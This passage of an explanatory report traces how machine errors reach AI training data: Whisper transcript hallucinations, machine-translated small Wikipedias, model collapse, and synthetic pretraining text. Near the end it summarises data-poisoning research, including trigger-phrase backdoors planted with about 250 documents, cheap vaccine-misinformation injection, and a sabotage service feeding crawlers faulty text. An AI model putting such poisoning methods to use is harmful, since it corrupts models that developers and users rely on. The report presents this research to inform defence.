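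Machine transcripts are also known to get from the public web into training data, because OpenAI found many among the transcripts it collected for Whisper. None of these studies followed a sentence that Whisper invented into a search result or a language model's training corpus, so the rest of the path is inference.

Suppose someone posts one of the interview recordings online with Whisper's subtitles, including the invented link to FEMA. A viewer who can hear the recording may notice that nobody said it, but a deaf viewer has no way to tell. A video search that indexes subtitles could return the clip to someone looking for disaster relief. If the site also publishes the transcript as a web page, the text could end up in a language model's training data.

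A developer who doubts a caption in an image collection can run a better captioner on the picture, which is how the Tencent team improved on older sets. Developers can't recheck a transcript in a plain-text corpus this way, because the text has been separated from its audio. A keyword filter can target a known phrase such as "Thank you for watching!", as it can with "vegetative electron microscopy", but it can't catch an illness or a killing that the transcription model invented in the middle of an interview.

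## Machine-translated articles in the smaller Wikipedias

An invented subtitle is a tiny part of the English text that a language model learns from, but a few hundred bad pages can be a large part of the training text in a language with few speakers and little writing online. Some of those pages are on Wikipedia, which has editions in more than 340 languages. A few editions have hardly any volunteers who speak the language, and outsiders have filled them with machine translations.

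### The Greenlandic edition

About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over running its Wikipedia around 2021, when it had some 1,500 articles, and deleted almost everything. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the articles, and that a growing number were pasted from machine translators.

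One article gave Canada a population of 41. Others had basic grammatical mistakes or meaningless words. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which discusses the case among other pressures on Greenlandic, notes that many pages looked plausible only to outsiders. The people who posted them were also outsiders and couldn't see the mistakes.

On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of editions, agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In its decision, posted on Meta-Wiki as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the committee blamed experimental Greenlandic machine translators for the early machine text and tools such as Google Translate for the later text. Both had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The committee's other reasons were that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, people in Greenland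 seemed to dislike the project, and a single active administrator had to find and delete the bad pages.

Translation tools can be much better in one direction than the other. Polar Journal reports that when Greenland's broadcaster KNR tried ChatGPT, its editor-in-chief was impressed by the translations of two Greenlandic texts into Danish, while most of the faults came in translating into Greenlandic. Two texts are very little evidence, but anyone who machine-translates articles for a Greenlandic encyclopedia has to translate into Greenlandic, the weaker direction in this test.

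### How much of the other editions is machine-translated

Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah they estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates were not based on a random sample. The magazine did its own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. The share of text that was machine-translated could be quite a bit lower, because a page was counted even if it had only one such passage.

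*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how different Wikipedia editions cover the same concepts, includes a repeatable count of translated or bot-edited articles. The researchers flagged an article if its author had used Wikipedia's own translation tool, which leaves a tag in the page history, or if accounts with names ending in "bot" had created it or done most of the recent editing. They flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 13.3% of all 889 articles they audited and 7% or less in most European editions.

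These numbers are close to the volunteers' figures but don't confirm them. A fluent speaker may have thoroughly corrected a tagged article, and a translation pasted in from a chatbot has no tag. The Swahili figure also covers only the concepts in that study.

Some machine-made articles aren't translations. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles. Bots created about 99% of them, many by putting different facts into the same few sentences. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues used software to remove duplicates, near-duplicates and text in the wrong script from every edition except English. This removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the removed articles were short. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for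 "reference".

A Wikipedia in a small language isn't necessarily bad. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much the filters removed, and 113 editions in the least-resourced languages were in the top tier. The filters caught one kind of failed translation, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from the English page, but they can't detect a mistranslation written in the right alphabet. The researchers write that there is no easy substitute for human readers in such cases.

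### From the articles into training data

Judah cites an estimate that Wikipedia accounted for more than half of the training data for AI models translating several African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. He also reports a German team's 2022 finding that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages.

A rough calculation shows why that matters:

bad share of training text = Wikipedia's share of the text × bad share of Wikipedia's text

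If Wikipedia makes up half of a model's training text in a small language, and half of that Wikipedia is uncorrected machine translation, then at least a quarter of the training text is uncorrected machine translation. An equally poor Wikipedia would matter far less in English, where it is a small part of a huge corpus.

According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article, whatever its quality. Benchmark developers often use only the best articles, so a model can learn from bad articles that don't appear in its tests.

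It is well documented that training corpora include whole Wikipedia editions, but less certain which Greenlandic pages reached which model. Older copies of the Greenlandic edition still contain the articles that Wehr deleted.

Wikipedia also influences which other pages get into a corpus. Tatariya and colleagues point out that a program widely used to sort Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia, and that developers often use Wikipedia as the standard of good text when they filter the web. If much of an edition is machine-made nonsense, the sorting program could classify similar nonsense as the real language, and the quality filter could then favour it. This is an inference that the team didn't test.

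### What models learn from translated text

Tatariya and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the Wikipedia case. They trained small models in 50 languages on raw Wikipedia text and on the filtered version, then tested how well the models sorted texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the removed text had been of little use. The Cebuano model improved by 12% when trained without duplicate text.

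Filtering lowered the score of the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, by 0.12. The Acehnese Wikipedia had only 13,000 articles, and filtering removed more than half of them. But when the researchers started with a model already trained on many other languages and trained it further on Acehnese, the filtered text gave a better score than the unfiltered text, by 0.08. The effect of removing bad text from a very small collection evidently depends on what the model has already learned.

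These filters mainly removed repetition, so the results are weak evidence about mistranslation. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested translated text directly. They machine-translated a large English corpus into Indonesian and Tamil. They trained some models on the translations, some on text originally written in each language (native text), and some on the translations followed by a smaller amount of native text. The models had to choose between two sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, so guessing would score 50%.

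| Training text, largest models | Indonesian grammar | Tamil grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Native text only | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translations only | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Translations, then native text | 54.5% | 72.8% |

The Indonesian model trained only on translations did no better than guessing. It may have trailed the native model partly because it had less training data, 2.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) against 4.3 billion. The two Tamil models had nearly equal amounts. But among medium-sized Tamil models, the one trained on translations did better, so differences of a few points here are weak evidence.

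The last row favors translated text. The Tamil model in that row had half as much native text as the native-only model but scored slightly higher, even though the translator was very poor at Tamil. The translator scored 4.6 for Tamil on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian.

A developer who trains on a contaminated Wikipedia is worse off than Velasco and Roque were in this experiment. They knew which text was translated and could put the native text last, whereas a small edition mixes both kinds without labels. They also had at least a billion tokens of native text for each language. To match that, the 1,500 Greenlandic articles would have had to average more than 600,000 tokens each.

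*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found that training on machine-translated text also makes English models worse. The researchers trained models on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. These models were worse than models trained on native English at predicting native text and at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Because machines translate into English better than into small languages, the researchers consider these results the best that could be expected from models trained on translations.

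None of these studies compared a model trained on a small Wikipedia's mistranslated articles with one trained on versions that fluent speakers had corrected. For a language like Inuktitut, that comparison would take many hours of work by fluent speakers, who are hard to find.

### Whether the loop closes

Judah's investigation describes a spiral in which bad articles train bad machine translators, which people then use to write more bad articles. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Bad articles certainly exist, and training corpora include whole Wikipedia editions. Experiments show that models trained on translated or repetitive text can do worse, though not always. The last step is only partly documented. People do fill small editions with bad machine translations, but nobody has traced a translator's mistake back to a bad Wikipedia article.

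The mistakes could have a simpler cause, which is a shortage of training text. A machine translator trained on very little Greenlandic will translate it badly even if all of that text was correct. People would then use it to write bad articles, and the result would look just like a spiral in which translators learn from bad articles and produce more of them. Bad training text could also come from outside Wikipedia, since machine translations make up a high share of web text in many smaller languages.

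Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether a later translator produces the meaningless words from Wehr's deleted articles. Those words would serve as markers, like the ones in the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles. Researchers could also measure how much damage the deleted articles do by training one translator with them and another without them.

### Translations that added false sentences

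In 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia found a different problem in AI-assisted translations, which read well but contained claims and sources that weren't in the original articles. Many came from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family that cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs with unrelated sources.

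Lebleu found several such errors in the first few translations on a list, so they weren't picked from thousands as the worst cases. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, replies in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that editors have flagged well under 1% of the project's 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. That figure depends on how many articles anyone has checked against their sources, which he doesn't say. Checking every citation in a random sample of a few hundred articles would be far more informative than either account.

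Zimmermann reports a study of 119 translations in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. He concludes that nobody should publish such output unreviewed.

The work in the study may have been more careful than usual. The study covered 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. An OKA job advertisement quoted by 404 Media listed pay of $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on size. A translator working full time would have two to eight hours for each. Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas. He also thinks the greatest risk comes when translators add material of their own. In the worst case he describes, a translator added bad material,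 and the AI draft made it easier to miss.

The editors agreed to block any OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then adds more of it, but they didn't ban OKA itself. Other editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless somebody in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA now tells its translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they haven't checked, and it is adding a second AI model to compare each translation with the original.

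### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

In November 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Its editors replaced it with a much broader one on 20 March 2026, after reports about AI text had begun to overwhelm them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

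The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may accept a model's basic copyedits to their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other editions into English.

Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation sets conditions for the second exception. The editor must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation, remove any hallucinations, and check that the text reflects its sources fairly. Raw output may go only into a draft or the editor's own pages, tagged for review by someone skilled in both languages.

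These rules cover translation into English, and other editions set their own. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition had already voted for a comprehensive ban, with nearly two-thirds in favour. A small edition could copy the English wording but would still need people to enforce it. The English Wikipedia had someone willing to check a page in a book about a French noble family, while the Greenlandic one had a single administrator for everything.

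### The case for more text

Zimmermann argues that a well-sourced translation gives readers something on a missing subject and later editors something to improve. Translators also fix weaknesses that were already in the source article, which made up 26% of corrections in OKA's study. But about half of OKA's articles are in Spanish and Portuguese, which have many readers who can correct them, so its experience may not apply to Inuktitut.

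Some developers deliberately produce machine translations for training. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a corpus in ten languages, including Swahili and Welsh, made by translating high-quality English web pages sentence by sentence. Its makers expected that even imperfect translations would preserve enough of a language's patterns to be useful in a model's early training. Velasco and Roque's Tamil results fit that expectation, provided that the model is then trained on native text. They also found that models trained on translations were worse at recognising toxic language, a task that depends more on knowing the culture.

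Somebody has to write the native text. In January 2026 Wikipedia gained an edition in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, after 16 years in the Incubator, the site where volunteers develop an edition until the Language Committee approves it. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the project had been dormant for many years until a local group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. The committee sent what was left of the Greenlandic edition to the Incubator, where Greenlandic speakers can resume work on it.

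## What happens to models trained on model output

Bad translations can harm a later model because their sentences are wrong. Training on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, can do harm even when every sentence is correct, because a model's output leaves out some of what was in its own training text. If developers train a second model on that output, and a third on the output of the second, the omissions add up. In this process, which researchers call model collapse, rare content disappears first, and quality can then decline.

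### How rare facts disappear

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents and only one of them mentions the month in which a rare plant flowers. An ideal model learns exactly how common each fact is and then writes 10,000 new documents. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mentioning the plant, so the chance that none of them does is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If the new documents leave out a fact, a model trained only on them can't learn it, and neither can later models trained the same way. A fact that survives one round can still drop out in the next.

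| Rounds of training on the previous model's output | Chance that a fact from 1 document has gone | Chance that a fact from 10 documents has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The model in this example makes no mistakes, so chance alone causes the damage. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a single item eventually fills the whole corpus if the rounds go on forever. Each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original share of the corpus.

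A false claim that appears in one document, such as a mention of an invented paper, also has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. But the average number of documents containing a claim stays the same each round, so the claims that survive must become more common. A claim that starts in one document and survives ten rounds appears in about six documents, on average.

### Why variety shrinks

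Variety also shrinks in things that differ by degree, such as height. Suppose a model fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the heights of M people by estimating the curve's two settings, the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The model then generates M new heights, and a new model fits a curve to those.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, measures the variance around the sample's own mean. That mean fits the sample a little better than the true mean does, so the estimate tends to be slightly too small:

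expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/M)

After n generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)^n of the original. With M = 100, about 37% is left after 100 generations.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects for this and keeps the average variance over many runs constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This can happen because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but one of each leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, but it grows enormously in a few, which keeps the average up. With M = 100 and the correction, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, compared with about 13% without the correction.

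*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run matters, not the average over many runs, because nobody can afford to train a long series of large language models many times.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected variance stays at about 98% of its starting value or higher, however long the process runs. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that simple models like this one collapse unless the data grows fast enough or developers keep the old data.

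### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper in Nature made model collapse widely known, also tested a language model. They took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million numerical weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a set as large as the original. The team repeated this for several generations and ran each experiment five times.

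The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 afterwards. For later generations trained without any of the original text, the paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28, but either way the later models still predicted Wikipedia much better than the untuned model did. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

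In the paper's best-known example, successive generations of a model continue a passage about medieval church towers. The first model, trained only on real text, stayed on the subject of churches but wrote that an 18th-century church "dates from the late 19th century", so it hallucinated before any collapse began. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

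Repetition seemed a possible cause, so the team penalised the models for repeating phrases. This made later generations worse, with about twice the original perplexity.

The team's use of beam search probably sped up the loss of variety. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording was unlikely to get into the next training set. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that cautious settings like this remove rare content from generated text. The experiment's conditions were also severe because the models had little or no original text to learn from after the first round.

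### Adding synthetic data to the original

Old web pages don't all disappear when a company releases a new model, and Common Crawl keeps its earlier snapshots. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models trained on model output in place of the original data with models trained on both.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size to train the next one. When each new set replaced the previous one, successive models got worse at predicting the original stories. Predictions stayed as good or improved slightly when the researchers instead added each new set to all the earlier ones.

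The added stories also gave later models more text, which could have explained the difference. So the team tried replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic sets. Predictions still got worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from a machine.)

Results were less reassuring for a model that generated faces. Adding synthetic pictures to the originals, rather than replacing them, prevented a breakdown, but the model's error kept rising, though much more slowly than when the team replaced the originals. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include rarer features like glasses and accessories.

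The team explained the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation's model labels a batch of examples, and the labels contain some random noise. Let *E* be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. If each batch replaces the last, the noise adds up:

error in generation *n* = *E* × *n*

If the team keeps every batch, the labels from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set when they arrive. Their noise therefore moves the model 1/*i* as far, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error:

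error in generation *n* = *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives errors as multiples of *E*. The figures for larger synthetic sets and for real data alone are approximations that hold when each batch is large.

| Generation | Replace with a new batch | Replace with a larger synthetic set each time | Add to all earlier data | Real data only, same total amount |
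|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

A developer who kept only the first batch would stay at 1. In this model, adding synthetic data never causes a disaster, but it doesn't help either, and any gain would come from more real data.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models. It also cites an earlier finding by Awan and Cai that an estimate made from one round of synthetic data usually has twice the variance of one made from the real data, which matches the 2 in the table.

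### Fresh data and several models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human-written data after the first generation, although people keep writing. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied the kind of model behind many image generators. They assumed that a share α of each generation's training data is fresh and real. When each generation adds only small errors, the effect of an error shrinks to (1 − α)^(2*m*) of its original size after *m* generations. After ten generations, that is about 12% with 10% fresh data and about a millionth with 50%.

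This doesn't bring the total to zero, because each new round can add its own errors. "Fresh" also means the data comes from the true distribution. If someone reads a hallucination in a chatbot's answer and repeats it on a new web page, the new text is human-written but contains the same error.

The web also contains text from several companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such models as a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that learns from it. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns from others that have no connection to a stable source, such as real data. In one of the paper's examples, a model that learns from a stable source still collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output.

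*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 1,000 small experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The share of synthetic text in the training data mattered far more than the number of models that had written it. When all of the text was synthetic, training on text from several models gave a perplexity (lower is better) only about 2 points lower than training on text from one. When half was synthetic, using several models had no benefit.

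### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows. They also used linear regression, but with a fixed synthetic share *p* and a fixed difference between the real and synthetic data. For large training sets, the error is roughly:

test error ≈ σ² × *d*/*n* + *p*² × *c*²

Here *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the labels and *c*² the difference between the rule behind the synthetic data and the true one. As the training set grows, the first term shrinks but the second doesn't, so the error eventually stops falling unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

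According to the paper, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse in this sense. But under the formula, the effect of 1% is tiny at first, because *p*² is only 0.0001. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, the two terms don't become equal until there are 10,000 examples per input. At a synthetic share of 24%, close to the latest estimate for the web, they are equal at about 17 examples per input. For a developer with limited data, the difference between 1% and 24% could matter more than the difference between 0% and 1%.

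Dohmatob's team also trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, another machine-written collection of children's stories. The models improved more slowly with added text when a larger share of it was synthetic. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but these runs showed only the slowdown. In a separate test with purely synthetic stories, using a bigger model didn't reliably help. Bigger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens but worse above about 30 billion.

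These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error that stays below 1.64 times its starting value is bounded but no longer improving. The two teams also made different assumptions about the flaws in synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser's linear model, the flaws come from random noise in earlier rounds. Dohmatob's team fixed the flaw in advance, so the synthetic data is wrong in the same way however much of it there is. That assumption could better describe a captioner that always calls one plant by another's name.

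*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reports that, in a simplified language model, training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse, but that a model trained on a mix of real and synthetic data can stay close to the original if developers carefully limit the synthetic share.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some definitions count any rise in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Others refer to the loss of variety, the loss of rare content, or additional data helping less than it should. The definition closest to hallucination is the appearance of content that the original data would not have produced.

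Researchers can therefore interpret the same result differently. In one experiment with a face generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the plateau supported their view that adding data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues found similar shifts within an earlier version of the Nature paper. Its proof about bell curves shows the fitted curve moving ever further from the original, but most of that distance comes from random drift in the mean, and little from the loss of rare values. In the language experiment, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so quality did fall, but the error didn't grow without limit.

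| Study | Original data in later rounds | Main test of collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | None, or 10% | Rare content disappears, then the output stops resembling the original | Collapse, but only slightly worse performance with 10% |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All of it | Error keeps growing | No collapse |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share | More data stops helping | Collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero |

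Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all their real data. They still regard the loss of rare content as a serious threat. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, so their conclusion isn't neutral, but the point about definitions doesn't depend on whether they are right. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reported that the field still had no general definition.

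### Synthetic data in pretraining

Many developers now generate synthetic text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out when this helps. The models had up to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

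The ordinary text came from unfiltered English pages in Common Crawl. A language model, Mistral-7B, produced two kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords found on web pages. The team then measured how well models predicted text from Wikipedia and 14 other collections.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
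|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same quality 5 to 10 times faster with larger amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The loss of rare facts may explain the difference between the two kinds of synthetic text. A rewritten page starts from a real page, so a rare fact on it has a good chance of surviving. A textbook chapter starts from only a few keywords, and the model has to supply the rest from what it has already learned. Kang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that some words common in the test collections were rare or missing in the training sets. Ordinary web text covered the widest range of words but didn't give the best results on its own, so a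 wide vocabulary isn't enough.

The speed-up may have come partly from cleaning up untidy web pages. Rewriting removes menus, spam and broken sentences, so a developer who had already filtered those out might gain less. The benefit of adding textbooks also seemed to shrink as models got larger.

These experiments can't show what happens after many generations, because the team ran only one round. The experiments also measured how well models predicted text, not whether the text was true, and a rewritten page with a wrong date can be just as easy to learn from as one with the right date. Kang and colleagues mention that the developers of Phi, a family of models trained partly on synthetic textbooks, acknowledge that their models have weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of hallucination.

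### Five generations of medical notes

A study of medical records shows how badly models can degrade when trained without any real data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a first generation of models on real clinical text, then trained each of four further generations only on the output of the one before. Every generation started from the same original base model, so any decline had to come from the data.

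The figures below are for a set of 790 clinical notes. Perplexity shows how poorly the models predicted real notes.

| Text | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic, round 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

In the first round, the vocabulary shrank by only 4%, but 29% of the medical terms disappeared. In a larger test with 216,307 radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample by the last round, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

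Another measure, the number of different words, went in the wrong direction when the team used a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 eye-clinic notes. It more than tripled, but most of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, and the terms for types of glaucoma declined by 78.5%.

Hospitals normally differ from this experiment because a real radiology report begins with a new patient's scan. Even a report drafted by AI can therefore add new information, and a doctor may correct it. In the experiment, He and colleagues also found that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more variety, while just generating more synthetic text didn't prevent collapse. The experiment is better evidence of what is lost first than of how quickly hospital records will decline.

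It also shows how losing rare content can lead to false statements. A model that no longer produces the word "fracture" may describe a broken bone as normal. The share of reports that wrongly reassured the reader tripled, to 40%.

### Newer models are still improving

New models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) have risen since 2022, while the AI-written share of the web was growing. This suggests that AI text on the web is not making each new model worse overall.

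Rising scores are evidence against a general collapse so far. They are much less informative about rare facts, because an average score can improve while a small part of it gets worse. For example, a model can get better at writing code but lose the ability to name an uncommon plant. Rising scores also don't show that AI text on the web is harmless, since developers can filter their training data and improve their methods at the same time.

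### Learning one false claim

Model collapse removes rare content, while a hallucination that spreads through training adds a particular false claim. A hallucination can spread this way without several generations of models or a large share of AI text. A model could learn that an invented paper exists from a corpus that is otherwise entirely human-written, and the model's average performance might not change.

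Xie and Hu also distinguish collapse from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training text. An accidental hallucination is neither, because it requires no attacker and no repeated training on model output. But poisoning experiments are the best available evidence of how few documents it takes to change a model.

A simple calculation shows why the total size of the corpus can be misleading. If a model learned perfectly from every document, its chance of giving a false answer would be roughly:

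false documents on the question ÷ all documents that answer the question

If a model repeated claims in proportion to how often they appeared in its training data, five documents describing an invented paper attributed to Claude Shannon would give it a 100% chance of repeating the error, provided no document denied that the paper exists. The chance would be only 0.05% for five false documents about a vaccine among 10,000 correct ones. Data voids are therefore a problem for training as well as search.

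Real models don't learn perfectly, and a handful of documents may have almost no effect on them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. One large model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Those were true facts, but models learn false ones the same way. The models in that study are several years old, and newer ones may need fewer examples.

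In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for about $5 and used them to replace one million tokens, or 0.001%, of a 100-billion-token training set. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than a model trained on clean data. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

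Alber's team estimated that an attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the articles' share of the training data. If it depends on the number of articles instead, a bigger model would not require more of them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included planted documents, in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every size of model write gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents.

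The two results may differ because of what else was in the training text. Ordinary documents gave the model no other way to continue the trigger phrase, whereas accurate writing about vaccines is plentiful and grows with the corpus. If that is the reason, an invented disease or paper would behave more like the trigger phrase, and a larger corpus would offer little protection. But Souly's team trained its models to react to a phrase, not to learn a claim about the world, so 250 documents isn't a threshold for learning a false fact.

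Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with accidental hallucinations, which would vary the number of copies of a false claim and test whether a model later repeats it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that an accidental error can get into models, but not how many copies it took.

A hallucination on one web page is unlikely to come near the numbers in these experiments. Copying can multiply it, as the 43 citations of Ben Williamson's phantom paper show. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake without anyone copying it. If thousands of people publish Whisper transcripts unchecked, the model's stock phrases can enter a training corpus thousands of times.

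## Filters, watermarks and provenance records

A developer's main chance to keep Whisper's stock phrases and other machine errors out of a model is before training, when software filters a web crawl to build the training corpus. These filters remove a great deal of junk, as engineers designed them to, but they don't check facts.

### What a corpus filter checks

A typical pipeline first drops pages from blocklisted sites, such as those hosting pornography or malware. It then extracts each page's main text and keeps only the languages the developer wants. Next, it applies quality rules, which may require, for example, that lines end with punctuation or that most words contain a letter. Some pipelines also use a model that scores how closely a page resembles good writing. The last step removes duplicates and near-duplicates.

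One of the blog posts about Google's nonexistent "September 2025" update would probably pass every step, because it is fluent English on an ordinary business site. Removing duplicates would help a little if ten sites had pasted the same post, because the model would train on one copy instead of ten. But if each site had used a chatbot to write its own post, the wording would differ and the software would keep all ten.

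*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on text that opponents of AI produce to sabotage training. One source was Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate mistakes. Three researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found false facts, misused programming commands or broken logic in 68%. These mistakes aren't hallucinations, because they are intentional, but they are a good test of whether filters detect errors in fluent text.

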